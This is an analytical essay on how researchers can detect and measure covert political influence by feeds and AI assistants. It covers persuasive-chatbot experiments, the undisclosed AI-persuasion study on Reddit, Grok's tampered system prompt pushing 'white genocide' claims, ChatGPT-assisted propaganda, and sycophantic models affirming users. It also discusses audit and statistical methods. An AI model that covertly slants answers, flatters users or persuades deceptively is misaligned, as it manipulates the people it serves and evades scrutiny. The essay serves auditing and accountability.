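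A persuasive chatbot can be built without the resources of a leading AI company. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer systems are probably even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters.

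### From open persuasion to hidden influence

The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so none of this is fully covert influence. In Lin and colleagues' study they also knew that it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. A hidden persuader might do better because people would not be on their guard, but the failed warnings in the autocomplete study suggest that being on guard makes little difference. Waldron describes an experiment in which a chatbot's arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs even among participants who thought it was a human expert. In both studies, the text itself seems to have mattered more than what people believed about its source.

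A covertly biased assistant would also have to be less forceful, because users would notice if it answered a question about tax forms with 22 claims in favour of one candidate. Across the instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. If that rate held for single claims in ordinary answers, which nobody has tested, two slanted claims would move a reader by about 0.6 points. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, this is 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 40,000 people in each group to detect it.

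The main uncertainty is therefore how much people would talk to these chatbots outside a study. Researchers paid participants to take part in these conversations, and David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, told Waldron that chatbots can only persuade people who engage with them. An assistant that people already consult for other reasons has less trouble getting them to engage than a campaign's chatbot does, but it would have to be slanted to influence them this way.

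### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure how well AI persuades people who do not know it is being used on them. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written replies under invented identities on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13 accounts, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

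Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that an unsigned draft of the results put the AI's replies at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That figure deserves little weight, partly because the researchers never published the paper. It also relies on deltas, which are public gestures by people who had asked for counterarguments rather than measured changes of opinion. The personas also make it hard to separate the AI's skill from the effect of false testimony, since a reply from a supposed rape victim carries an authority that the same argument would lack without the lie.

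The human baseline is also a problem, because ordinary users choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. Suppose a quarter of human replies are careful and earn a delta 9% of the time, while the rest are jokes or brief remarks that earn a delta 1% of the time. The human average is then 3%. An AI that wrote only careful replies and earned deltas 9% of the time would look three times as persuasive as people, even though it was no more persuasive than a person who replied carefully.

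The draft also noted that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is some evidence that they were unaware, but Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that human researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them, so it is weaker evidence that an unsupervised system's comments would also go unnoticed.

The reaction resembled the one to Facebook's emotion experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers argued that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rules. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned them that the study would be "exceptionally challenging"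 and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The deception therefore lost the trust of the forum's users and produced almost no usable evidence.

### The change to Grok's instructions

The clearest public case of someone altering a widely used assistant to push a political claim involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible, but it began publishing the instructions afterwards.

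Grok's replies were public and many users saw them, so there is little doubt about exposure. The incident is also good evidence that someone intended Grok to take a particular line, whether or not the company's leaders knew. But nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's opinion, and the influence was far from covert. People noticed within hours because the subject kept appearing in replies where it made no sense.

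A subtler instruction could have tilted Grok's answers only when users asked about South Africa. Few users would have noticed, because each would have seen one plausible answer. Publicly known cases are therefore likely to be the clumsy ones. This is a reason to look for better-hidden cases, though it doesn't show that any exist. xAI's published instructions help people detect a slant only if the live system uses the same text, and a company can also slant a model through training, without writing any instruction.

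### Propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT

People outside an AI company can use its products for covert influence without altering them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two campaigns whose accounts the company banned, one Russian and one Iranian. AI played a very different role in each.

The Russian operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that much of what it published was their own research.

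One report described an influence operation that OpenAI called the widest-reaching it had come across. The operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

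The operation relied on impersonation, a real school event and journalists who reported on it. The operatives could probably have done most of this without ChatGPT, so the operation should not count as a success for AI persuasion. Their own reports are poor evidence of what they achieved. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had not caused, much as Cambridge Analytica exaggerated its abilities to potential clients.

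AI contributed more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles for small outlets, which published almost 100 of them. The UK-based Middle East Monitor carried at least 21. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write publishable English. The AI's wording reached readers who did not know where it came from. OpenAI could not identify who was behind the campaign, and no one has published a measurement of its effect on readers' opinions.

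OpenAI found that placing stories in established media reached more people than running fake social media accounts. Another OpenAI report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), describes an elaborate campaign that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel but reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers several operations that all used AI-written content but achieved very different results. The amount of AI-written text in a campaign is therefore a poor guide to its reach, let alone its effect.

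These reports cover only operators whom OpenAI caught using its products. A careful group running an open model on its own computers would not appear in them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions reports that political campaigns and covert operations now hold two-way text conversations with voters, which would be closer to what the experiments tested.

### Assistants in ordinary use

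Chatbots may influence people without anyone intending it. The Transmitter describes a March 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models "objective" or "fair". An assistant that agrees with everyone would not push a country to the left or right, but it could make people on both sides more certain of their views. A study that measured only the average opinion would miss this effect.

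Assistants that search the web also influence users through their choice of sources. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the summary of a May 2026 audit by Mowafak Allaham, who put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 16% of the sources they cited appeared to be AI-generated. This figure measures exposure to AI-written pages, which can still be accurate. Any method of identifying such pages also makes mistakes. If Allaham's method missed 10% of AI-written pages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 13%.

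No one appears to have run a field experiment on assistants comparable to Meta's experiments on feeds, or to have published a measurement of whether assistants changed votes in the November 2026 US midterms. AI companies could run such an experiment by giving a random share of consenting users a version with different instructions for political questions, then surveying both groups.

### Why assistants are harder to audit than feeds

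Researchers can record a feed with a browser extension and compare the posts in it with the posts that were available. An assistant has no pool of answers to compare against, because it composes each one on request. Conversations with assistants are private and often more sensitive than a list of posts, so fewer people will share them. Some assistants also remember earlier conversations, so an auditor's account with no history may receive different answers from a regular user's.

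An assistant can also answer the same question differently each time, because its word choice is partly random. Suppose one version favours one side in 60% of its answers to a question and another does so in 50%. A screenshot of a single answer could come from either. By Lehr's rule, an auditor would need about 400 answers from each version to tell them apart, since the difference is 0.2 standard deviations (16/0.2² = 400). By the time the auditor has analysed them, the company may have replaced the model or edited its instructions, and outsiders cannot test the old version.

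Paired-prompt audits solve part of this problem. The auditor writes two requests that differ in only one respect, such as the political side they favour, and submits each many times in fresh conversations. Raters who do not know the purpose of the audit then score the answers. In an invented example, the auditor asks for a short argument for each side of four issues, 100 times per side, and counts how often the assistant adds an unrequested counterargument.

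| Issue | Added to the left-wing case | Added to the right-wing case | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Gun laws | 25% | 45% | +20 |
| Immigration | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Taxes | 35% | 25% | −10 |
| Average | 27.5% | 37.5% | +10 |

For these eight requests, the average difference of 10 points is about three times its standard error of 3.2 points, so the assistant almost certainly treats them unequally. But the auditor probably wants to know whether it treats the two sides unequally in general, which depends on how much the difference varies between issues. The four differences have a standard deviation of 14 points, so the standard error of their average is 7 points (14/√4). The 10-point gap could then easily reflect which four issues the auditor happened to pick. Adding 40 more issues would reduce this uncertainty, but asking each question a thousand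 times would not.

The same method can test personalisation if the auditor keeps the question fixed and changes only the description of the user, for instance from a conservative nurse to a liberal one. Auditors still have to choose and defend a baseline for equal treatment, as they do with search results, because a gap between answers can reflect accuracy. If one request in a pair rests on a false claim, a good assistant should include more corrections in that answer.

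Regular audits with a fixed set of questions can also catch sudden changes. An auditor who asked Grok the same hundred everyday questions each morning and counted mentions of South Africa would have spotted the May 2025 change at once. The same audit would have missed an instruction that affected only questions about South Africa, unless one of the hundred was about it.

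## What each measurement design can show

An audit can show that an assistant is slanted without showing whether anyone's opinion changed. Other methods of measuring covert influence leave similar gaps. The table compares the nine cases on the five claims. "Untested" means nobody has published a measurement that could settle the claim.

| Case | Intent | Exposure | Effect | Outcome | Unawareness |
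|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's emotion experiment | Established | Established | Established for wording, not for mood | Untested | Established |
| Google's rankings and spam filter | Not established | Disputed for search, established for spam in new accounts | Established only with an imitation search engine | Untested | Mostly, with the imitation |
| Cambridge Analytica | Established | Partly established | Untested, probably small | Untested, unlikely | Probable |
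| YouTube recommendations | Not part of the claim | Rabbit hole mostly refuted since 2019 | Large, rapid effects refuted, slow ones untested | Untested | Untested |
| Facebook and Instagram in 2020 | Untested | Established | Large short-term effects refuted | Inconclusive for votes | Untested |
| X's feed | Not established | Established | Established for policy opinions | Untested | Untested for X's own ranking |
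| TikTok in Romania | Established for paid promotion, not for Russia | Partly established | Untested | Untested | Probable |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Not part of the claim | Established | Untested in public | Untested | Partly established |
| AI assistants | Established for Grok and propaganda campaigns | Established for Grok, little measured elsewhere | Established for assistants that researchers slanted | Untested | Established in experiments |

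The evidence is strongest for exposure, because outsiders can often record what a system shows. But a large change in exposure can have very little effect. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, exposure fell by 0.77 standard deviations, but their attitudes barely changed.

Few cases have good evidence of both intent and effect. Investigators found signs of intent in the records of Cambridge Analytica and the Romanian campaign, but nobody had measured voters' opinions in a way that could isolate either campaign's effect. Researchers measured effects most clearly when they had created the slant themselves, so their results provide no evidence of a company's intent.

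Only studies that tested a change the experimenters had designed have good evidence for all three of exposure, effect and unawareness. Among systems in ordinary use, X's feed has the most complete evidence, lacking only a test of unawareness.

Studies also disagree partly because their designs differ. The slanted writing assistants shifted opinions by about 0.4 standard deviations within minutes, while the feed experiments found effects between zero and about 0.12 over days or months. The X experiment switched ranking on for some users, whereas Meta's only switched it off.

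### Laboratory experiments and test accounts

Laboratory experiments can establish that an effect exists and test whether people noticed it, but the effects they measure tend to be larger than those in the wider population. Researchers pay participants to concentrate, and participants usually answer questions before the effect fades. For example, if a shift of 0.4 standard deviations faded by two thirds, and only one person in ten used the assistant for political writing, the average shift across the population would be about 0.013 standard deviations.

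Sock-puppet audits can support only claims about exposure. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes a typical one on YouTube. The researchers ran automated Firefox browsers on machines in Kyrgyzstan, set the language to Kyrgyz, and recorded which videos appeared on the homepage, in search results, in the sidebar and on autoplay. They used each account only once so one test could not affect the next.

These audits mislead when the accounts behave differently from people. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a benchmark from real users, nobody can tell whether the findings apply outside the test. Data-processing errors can also produce a false finding. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, at first found that the systems favoured venues listed by third-party data providers (odds ratio 1.70, where 1 means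 no association). The association disappeared (0.84) after the researchers fixed errors in matching venue names, because those errors were correlated with whether a provider listed the venue.

Counterfactual bots separate the recommender's contribution from the user's history. Sapiezynski used a related method on TikTok, cloning accounts after a shared start and testing different feed controls on the copies. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) goes further by separating an account's attributes from its behaviour, so that auditors can vary one and hold the other fixed. But because bots have no opinions, they cannot show whether a feed changes people's opinions, and a language model's simulation of how a teenager scrolls still needs checking against real teenagers.

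### Changing real people's feeds

Experiments on real users can support claims about both exposure and effect. They usually need the platform's help, which companies rarely give (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). Researchers can do without that help by paying people to switch feeds or by re-ranking posts in the user's browser.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which ran on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative added news from 95 credible sources, and another promoted posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no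 detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

The browser extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw normal feeds there. This probably made the measured effect smaller than it would have been if their phone feeds had changed too. Participation fell from 16,823 responses in the sign-up survey to 3,739 in the last one. People left the groups at similar rates, so the comparison is probably fair, but those who stayed may not be typical users.

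Platform-run experiments can record more of what people see and do, but they also have trouble recruiting typical users. According to Allcott and colleagues, Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, but only 1.3% consented and 0.5% completed the first survey. Researchers can weight such a sample to match the population's age or politics, but not its willingness to join a study. The company can also change the conditions during an experiment. The experiment on political advertisements was supposed to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing them after election day.

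Internal holdout groups avoid the recruitment problem because the company selects users without asking them. The groups can be very large and run long enough to detect slow effects. Facebook found in internal studies that removing some incentives for engagement reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation, according to Tech Policy Press, and changed its ranking as a result. But a company may measure only engagement, as TikTok seems to have done, or publish only the results it likes.

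### Tracing accounts and comparing before with after

Forensic tracing of accounts can support claims about who ran a campaign and whether they hid their identity. The typical error is to treat the size of a network as a measure of its influence. Tracing also covers only the operations that someone has detected.

Before-and-after analysis is often the only option when a platform changes its system for everyone at once. It can support a claim about exposure, but it is unreliable when something else changed at the same time, as happened around Elon Musk's endorsement of Trump.

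### From "not significant" to "smaller than"

Cunningham called the discussion of Meta's 2020 experiments "distressingly non-quantitative" because people argued over whether changing a feed had an effect instead of how large the effect could be. The experiments' upper limit of 0.03 standard deviations is compatible with the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found, but people in the debate treated the first result as "no effect" and the second as an effect.

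Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is too small to matter. They set upper and lower limits based on the smallest effect they would care about, and *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises them to do so in advance. They then run two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is below the upper limit and above the lower one. Equivalently, according to lecture slides by Jack Fitzgerald of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the effect passes the test at the 5% level if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

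For example, when Gauthier and colleagues switched off the algorithm on X, political attitudes moved by 0.017 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.0227. The 90% confidence interval is 0.017 ± 1.645 × 0.0227, or −0.020 to 0.054. The effect passes the test with limits of ±0.10, which contain the whole interval, but fails with limits of ±0.05 because the upper end of the interval is just outside them.

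Instead of "not significant", the effect can therefore be reported as "probably smaller than 0.054 standard deviations", which is 2.7 percentage points on an evenly split question. Whether that is small depends on the question, so people who already know the result should not choose the limits for what counts as small.

Some results are neither significant nor small, such as one attitude measure in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which had bounds from 0.001 to 0.111 standard deviations. A study can also be precise for one purpose and imprecise for another. Allcott and colleagues had a precise result for opinions of Trump, but they could not rule out that $1,000 of advertising gained a party up to 30 net votes, five times an estimate for television.

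Equivalence tests also help explain why the outcome column in the table contains no established effects. If the true effect is zero, a study with 80% power to show that it is smaller than d standard deviations needs about

n ≈ 17 / d²

people in each group. To reverse Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin in 2016, about 0.385% of voters would have had to switch to Clinton, an average effect of 0.0077 standard deviations. Ruling out an effect of that size would take about 290,000 people per group, far more than any experiment on attitudes described here.

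Researchers in other fields also tend to treat non-significant results as zero. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* re-tested 135 claims of no effect from 81 articles in leading journals. Even with lenient limits, it concluded that standard methods probably miss real effects unacceptably often.

### Outcomes the system could not have affected

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause could not have affected. If an analysis finds an effect on it anyway, something is wrong with the analysis. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, a study of liver cancer treatments, compared rates of knee osteoarthritis between patients on the two treatments. The drugs should not affect the knees, so a difference would have suggested that the two groups were not comparable to begin with.

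Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar check. They compared the contents of the groups' chronological feeds before the experiment, when the assignment could not yet have changed anything, and found no difference.

Negative controls would be even more useful in before-and-after studies. After Musk's endorsement, views of his posts grew 52% more than those of other prominent accounts. Researchers could compare how often television news mentioned Musk and the owners of those accounts, since X's ranking has little direct influence over television. If mentions of Musk also grew about 50% more than mentions of the others, publicity would be enough to explain the jump on X. If mentions of him stayed flat, a change to the algorithm would be more plausible.

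This control is not perfect, because television producers also read X. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* recommends choosing outcomes that data have already shown to be unaffected. Even a clean result is not conclusive, because two biases can cancel each other out, as *Negative controls* warns. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore advises researchers to state in advance which bias they are looking for and which way it should push the result.

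### Changing the feeds of whole groups of friends

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* compares feed experiments to a flawed test of whether high electricity demand causes blackouts. If researchers raise demand at a few random substations, the rest of the grid compensates. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Either way, the two groups look alike, and the researchers wrongly conclude that demand doesn't matter.

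In social media experiments, people whose feeds have not been changed share posts with people whose feeds have. Cluster randomisation reduces this spillover by giving connected people the same treatment. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that software first divides a network into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them, and the experimenter then assigns each whole cluster to one treatment. Meta has used this approach, and LinkedIn has used clusters built around individual members.

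In the earlier example, a ranking system makes people 0.02 standard deviations more hostile directly and another 0.10 through friends' angrier posts. If 80% of a person's friends were in the same cluster, and the indirect effect were proportional to that share, an experiment that assigned whole clusters would detect an effect of 0.10 (0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10) instead of only 0.02.

The cost is a larger sample, because friends resemble one another and each additional friend adds less information. The required number of people increases by a factor of

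1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people per cluster and r is the correlation between members' answers. With 100 people per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 6. An experiment that needed 6,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 would now need about 38,000.

According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, no known randomised social media trial had assigned whole subnetworks as of 2025. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) comes close, although it tested messages rather than a feed algorithm. The researchers grouped users into clusters based on who had mentioned whom, and first assigned whole clusters. They then varied who received the treatment, so that some people had many treated contacts and others few. This let them estimate the effect of receiving the treatment separately from the effect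 of having contacts who received it.

Experiments that randomize by clusters of friends miss some spillovers. A politician or commentator who posts more angrily because angry posts rank higher has readers in every cluster. Measuring that effect would require changing the ranking for whole countries, and there are too few countries for a precise estimate.

### Asking people what they noticed

Researchers often keep participants "blind" by not telling them which group they are in. Allcott and colleagues, for instance, told participants that their feeds might change, but not that the study concerned advertisements. Blinding makes participants less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want, but it does not establish that they noticed nothing.

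To find out whether participants noticed a change, researchers have to ask them. They should start with an open question about whether anything seemed different, before the survey gives any hints, and then ask participants to guess which group they were in. If the two groups are equal in size and 55% of participants guess correctly, about 10% probably knew, assuming the rest guessed at random (2 × 55% − 100%). The control group should answer the same questions, because some people report changes that never happened.

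Researchers should end by asking participants whether the change influenced them, because people can notice a system without noticing its influence. Users of the slanted writing assistants could see every suggestion, but most denied that the suggestions had affected their opinions. Researchers can also compare opinion shifts between people who noticed the change and people who did not. This comparison is no longer randomised, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but a similar shift in both would make covert influence more credible.

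### A test that both sides could accept

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Suppose X and its critics dispute whether its ranking changes political opinions. They could agree on 0.05 standard deviations as the smallest effect that matters. Testing for an effect that small would take about 7,000 people per group. A 90% confidence interval entirely above 0.05 would support the critics, and one entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 would support X. Any other result would be inconclusive, and both sides would agree in advance to run a larger study if that happened.

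The critics should choose some of the outcomes and vulnerable groups, because otherwise they could say the study had examined the wrong ones. X's representatives should approve the baseline feed for the same reason. The plan would also need a limit on harm. Meta's 2020 project had a rule, modelled on clinical trials, for stopping an experiment if it affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

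That project fixed its analyses in advance but did not settle what a null result would mean, so Meta and the academics argued about it afterwards. Stray and colleagues involved more outsiders: they held a public competition for new ranking algorithms, had expert judges assess the entries, and registered ten outcomes beforehand. But the contestants all wanted to improve feeds, and no platform had agreed to accept the results.

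A standing panel of data donors would record what people saw before anyone made an accusation. Stening's *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project* reports that Northeastern University began recruiting one with a $15.7 million grant from the National Science Foundation. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* reports data from about 10,000 people since November 2022, with 2,000 to 3,000 still active, and invites other academics to propose studies. The panel is large enough to measure exposure but too small to measure effects on attitudes, since an experiment on 2,500 people could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.11 standard deviations.

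Panels also attract some kinds of people more than others. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) cites research finding that people were more likely to donate data if they trusted the researchers and distrusted Facebook. A platform could reasonably object to a panel made up of its critics, so researchers should measure participants' trust in the platform when they join and recruit more people who trust it. Privacy is another obstacle. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes tools that extract only the data a study needs, but argues that some studies also need safeguards for storing, sharing and deleting that data.

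Even a good panel cannot show why feeds changed unless the platform keeps a log of changes to its system. Published code is a poor substitute. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) had only part of the company's code, and lists the points where missing settings stopped the analysis. A useful log would give the date of each change, what it altered and which users received it. The platform could deposit each entry with an independent body on the same day, sealed for a time if it contained trade secrets, so that nobody could rewrite it after a dispute began. If the platform also introduced major changes to a random half of the panel a few weeks early, its routine updates would also serve as experiments.

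## The cost of each error and the evidence each response needs

A well-designed study of covert influence can take years, and regulators, judges and voters often have to decide what to do before the results arrive. How sure they should be depends on how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do.

### What false alarms cost

Experiments on warnings about disinformation are the closest evidence of how alarm affects the people who hear it. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) randomly divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One group read an alarmist article about online disinformation. The second read a balanced article that cited the same studies, plus others showing that false news has limited reach, and the third, the control group, read nothing. The table shows the differences from the control group on seven-point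 scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Sees disinformation as a problem | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Satisfied with American democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Supports restricting speech online | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
| Accepts election results even if the winner used false claims | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |

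Judging by the intervals, the alarmist article's effects on satisfaction and on support for restrictions were each about 0.12 standard deviations. X's algorithm shifted political attitudes by about as much over seven weeks, although here people answered right after reading. Both of the article's effects were barely significant, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven outcomes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to build up because people hear such warnings all the time. Critics of platforms say the same about the small effects of feeds, and both arguments need long-term evidence.

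A 2026 study by Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett also found that warnings lower satisfaction with democracy, but it casts doubt on whether balancing them would help. According to Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*, messages about misinformation lowered satisfaction whether they described it as highly influential or relatively rare, so simply raising the subject may cause some of the drop.

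Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Whether this shift is harmful depends on how much trust each deserved.

False alarms also give losing candidates and their supporters an excuse to reject an election result. Someone who thinks an algorithm deceived the voters has little reason to accept it, and Donald Trump encouraged that belief with his tweet about Google and 16 million votes. The alarmist article did not significantly change people's acceptance of election results, but the experiment could not rule out a drop of 0.32 points, which is larger than the drop in satisfaction.

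Governments can also use the fear of manipulation to silence critics. *Misinformed about misinformation* cites a count of more than 120 journalists arrested or imprisoned under misinformation laws since 2016. Some of these governments would probably have found another pretext, so the count overstates the harm caused by the fear itself.

### Does public debate exaggerate the problem?

False alarms can also direct policy at the wrong target. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that commentators overstate how much false and extremist content the average person sees, blame algorithms for exposure that people mostly seek out, and mistake correlations for proof that social media causes problems such as polarisation.

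Much of the exaggeration comes from leaving out the denominator, the total amount of content people saw. The Russian posts that may have reached 126 million Americans on Facebook made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their News Feeds. In 2020 a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden drew 17 million views across several platforms. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 drew 776 million views, or 0.04% of all views that quarter. Seventeen million views would be less than 0.001% of that quarter's total.

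Counting likes and shares instead of views also makes misinformation seem more common than it is. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. A researcher who saw only the widely shared links would overestimate the proportion of clicks going to fake news sites almost threefold. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

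Budak and colleagues want platforms and researchers to concentrate on the small groups who consume most of this material, and on the politicians and television channels that spread falsehoods to much larger audiences. They cite Parler, a far-right social network that went offline after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Overall consumption of fringe content did not detectably fall, because people moved to similar sites.

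Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) dispute both the low exposure and the lack of effects. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, they argue that misinformation is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions, and that it does affect important beliefs and behaviour. The definition matters because many of the figures that Budak and colleagues use count visits to sites on a list of untrustworthy sources. Such counts leave out misleading stories in mainstream newspapers and include accurate stories on listed sites.

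Researchers also disagree about whether misinformation is only a symptom of deeper problems, such as distrust of institutions. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* points out that symptoms can also cause harm. Distrust may lead people to believe falsehoods, which then deepen the distrust. *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case against two critics, Altay and Mercier.

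Neither side's figures show how common covert algorithmic influence is. The X experiment suggests that a feed can shift opinions by showing people more posts from activists. Those posts need not be false or extreme, so a count of misinformation would miss this influence. Budak and colleagues accept that harms may be greater outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is much less research, and may have been greater before platforms changed their systems.

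### What misses cost

Some harms accumulate without showing up in short studies. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* gives the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so researchers relying on a two-week trial would conclude that smoking keeps people calm and slim.

Like feed experiments, trials in which individuals quit social media can miss harm to whole groups of friends. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that mass adoption may have harmed even teenagers who never joined. When a group of friends arranges everything through one app, a teenager who quits alone may become lonelier, even if the whole group would be happier without it. The trial would then give the wrong answer about the app's effect on the group.

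Missing real influence is also serious because ending the influence may not reverse its effects, as the experiment on X suggests. A regulator who acts five years late may therefore prevent further harm without undoing much of the harm already done.

Failing to detect real covert influence also leaves companies' power unchecked, which is a harm even if they never misuse it. Meta's emergency changes to its feed around the 2020 election, for example, may well have been sensible, but voters had no way to remove the people who made them.

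Companies have a reason not to look for harm, because evidence of it invites regulation. Amy Orben and Nathan Matias described the resulting cycle in a 2025 paper summarised by the University of Cambridge. Companies underfund safety research and leave it to outsiders, who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives too late, governments struggle to regulate without it, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research. TikTok fits this description, because it measured engagement when it tested a safeguard but apparently didn't measure mental health.

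Arguing from hidden harm is dangerous because anyone can claim that a harm is too slow or too widespread to measure. Such a claim justifies looking harder for evidence, but not assuming that the harm exists.

### A threshold for acting

A standard result from decision theory combines the two costs into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the influence is real. Acting is a mistake only if it is not real, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Doing nothing is a mistake only if it is real, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C(miss). Acting is better when

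p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two possible errors. Suppose that a needless request for data does 1 unit of harm, mostly in staff time and risks to privacy, while failing to ask about a real problem does 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For annulling an election, suppose that throwing out a valid result does 9 units of harm and letting a manipulated one stand does 1. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

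The table adds two responses in between. All the costs are illustrative. The last column reuses the screenshots and the good test from the earlier Bayes' rule example, and again starts from a 10% probability.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act above | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the platform for data | 1 : 9 | 10% | Suggestive screenshots (17%) |
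| Try a safeguard on some users | 1 : 3 | 25% | One positive result from a good test (64%) |
| Order a permanent change to the ranking | 1 : 1 | 50% | One positive result from a good test (64%) |
| Annul an election | 9 : 1 | 90% | Two positive results from good tests (97%) |

Two positive results reach 97% only if the tests are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Two audits that use the same faulty baseline provide little more evidence than one.

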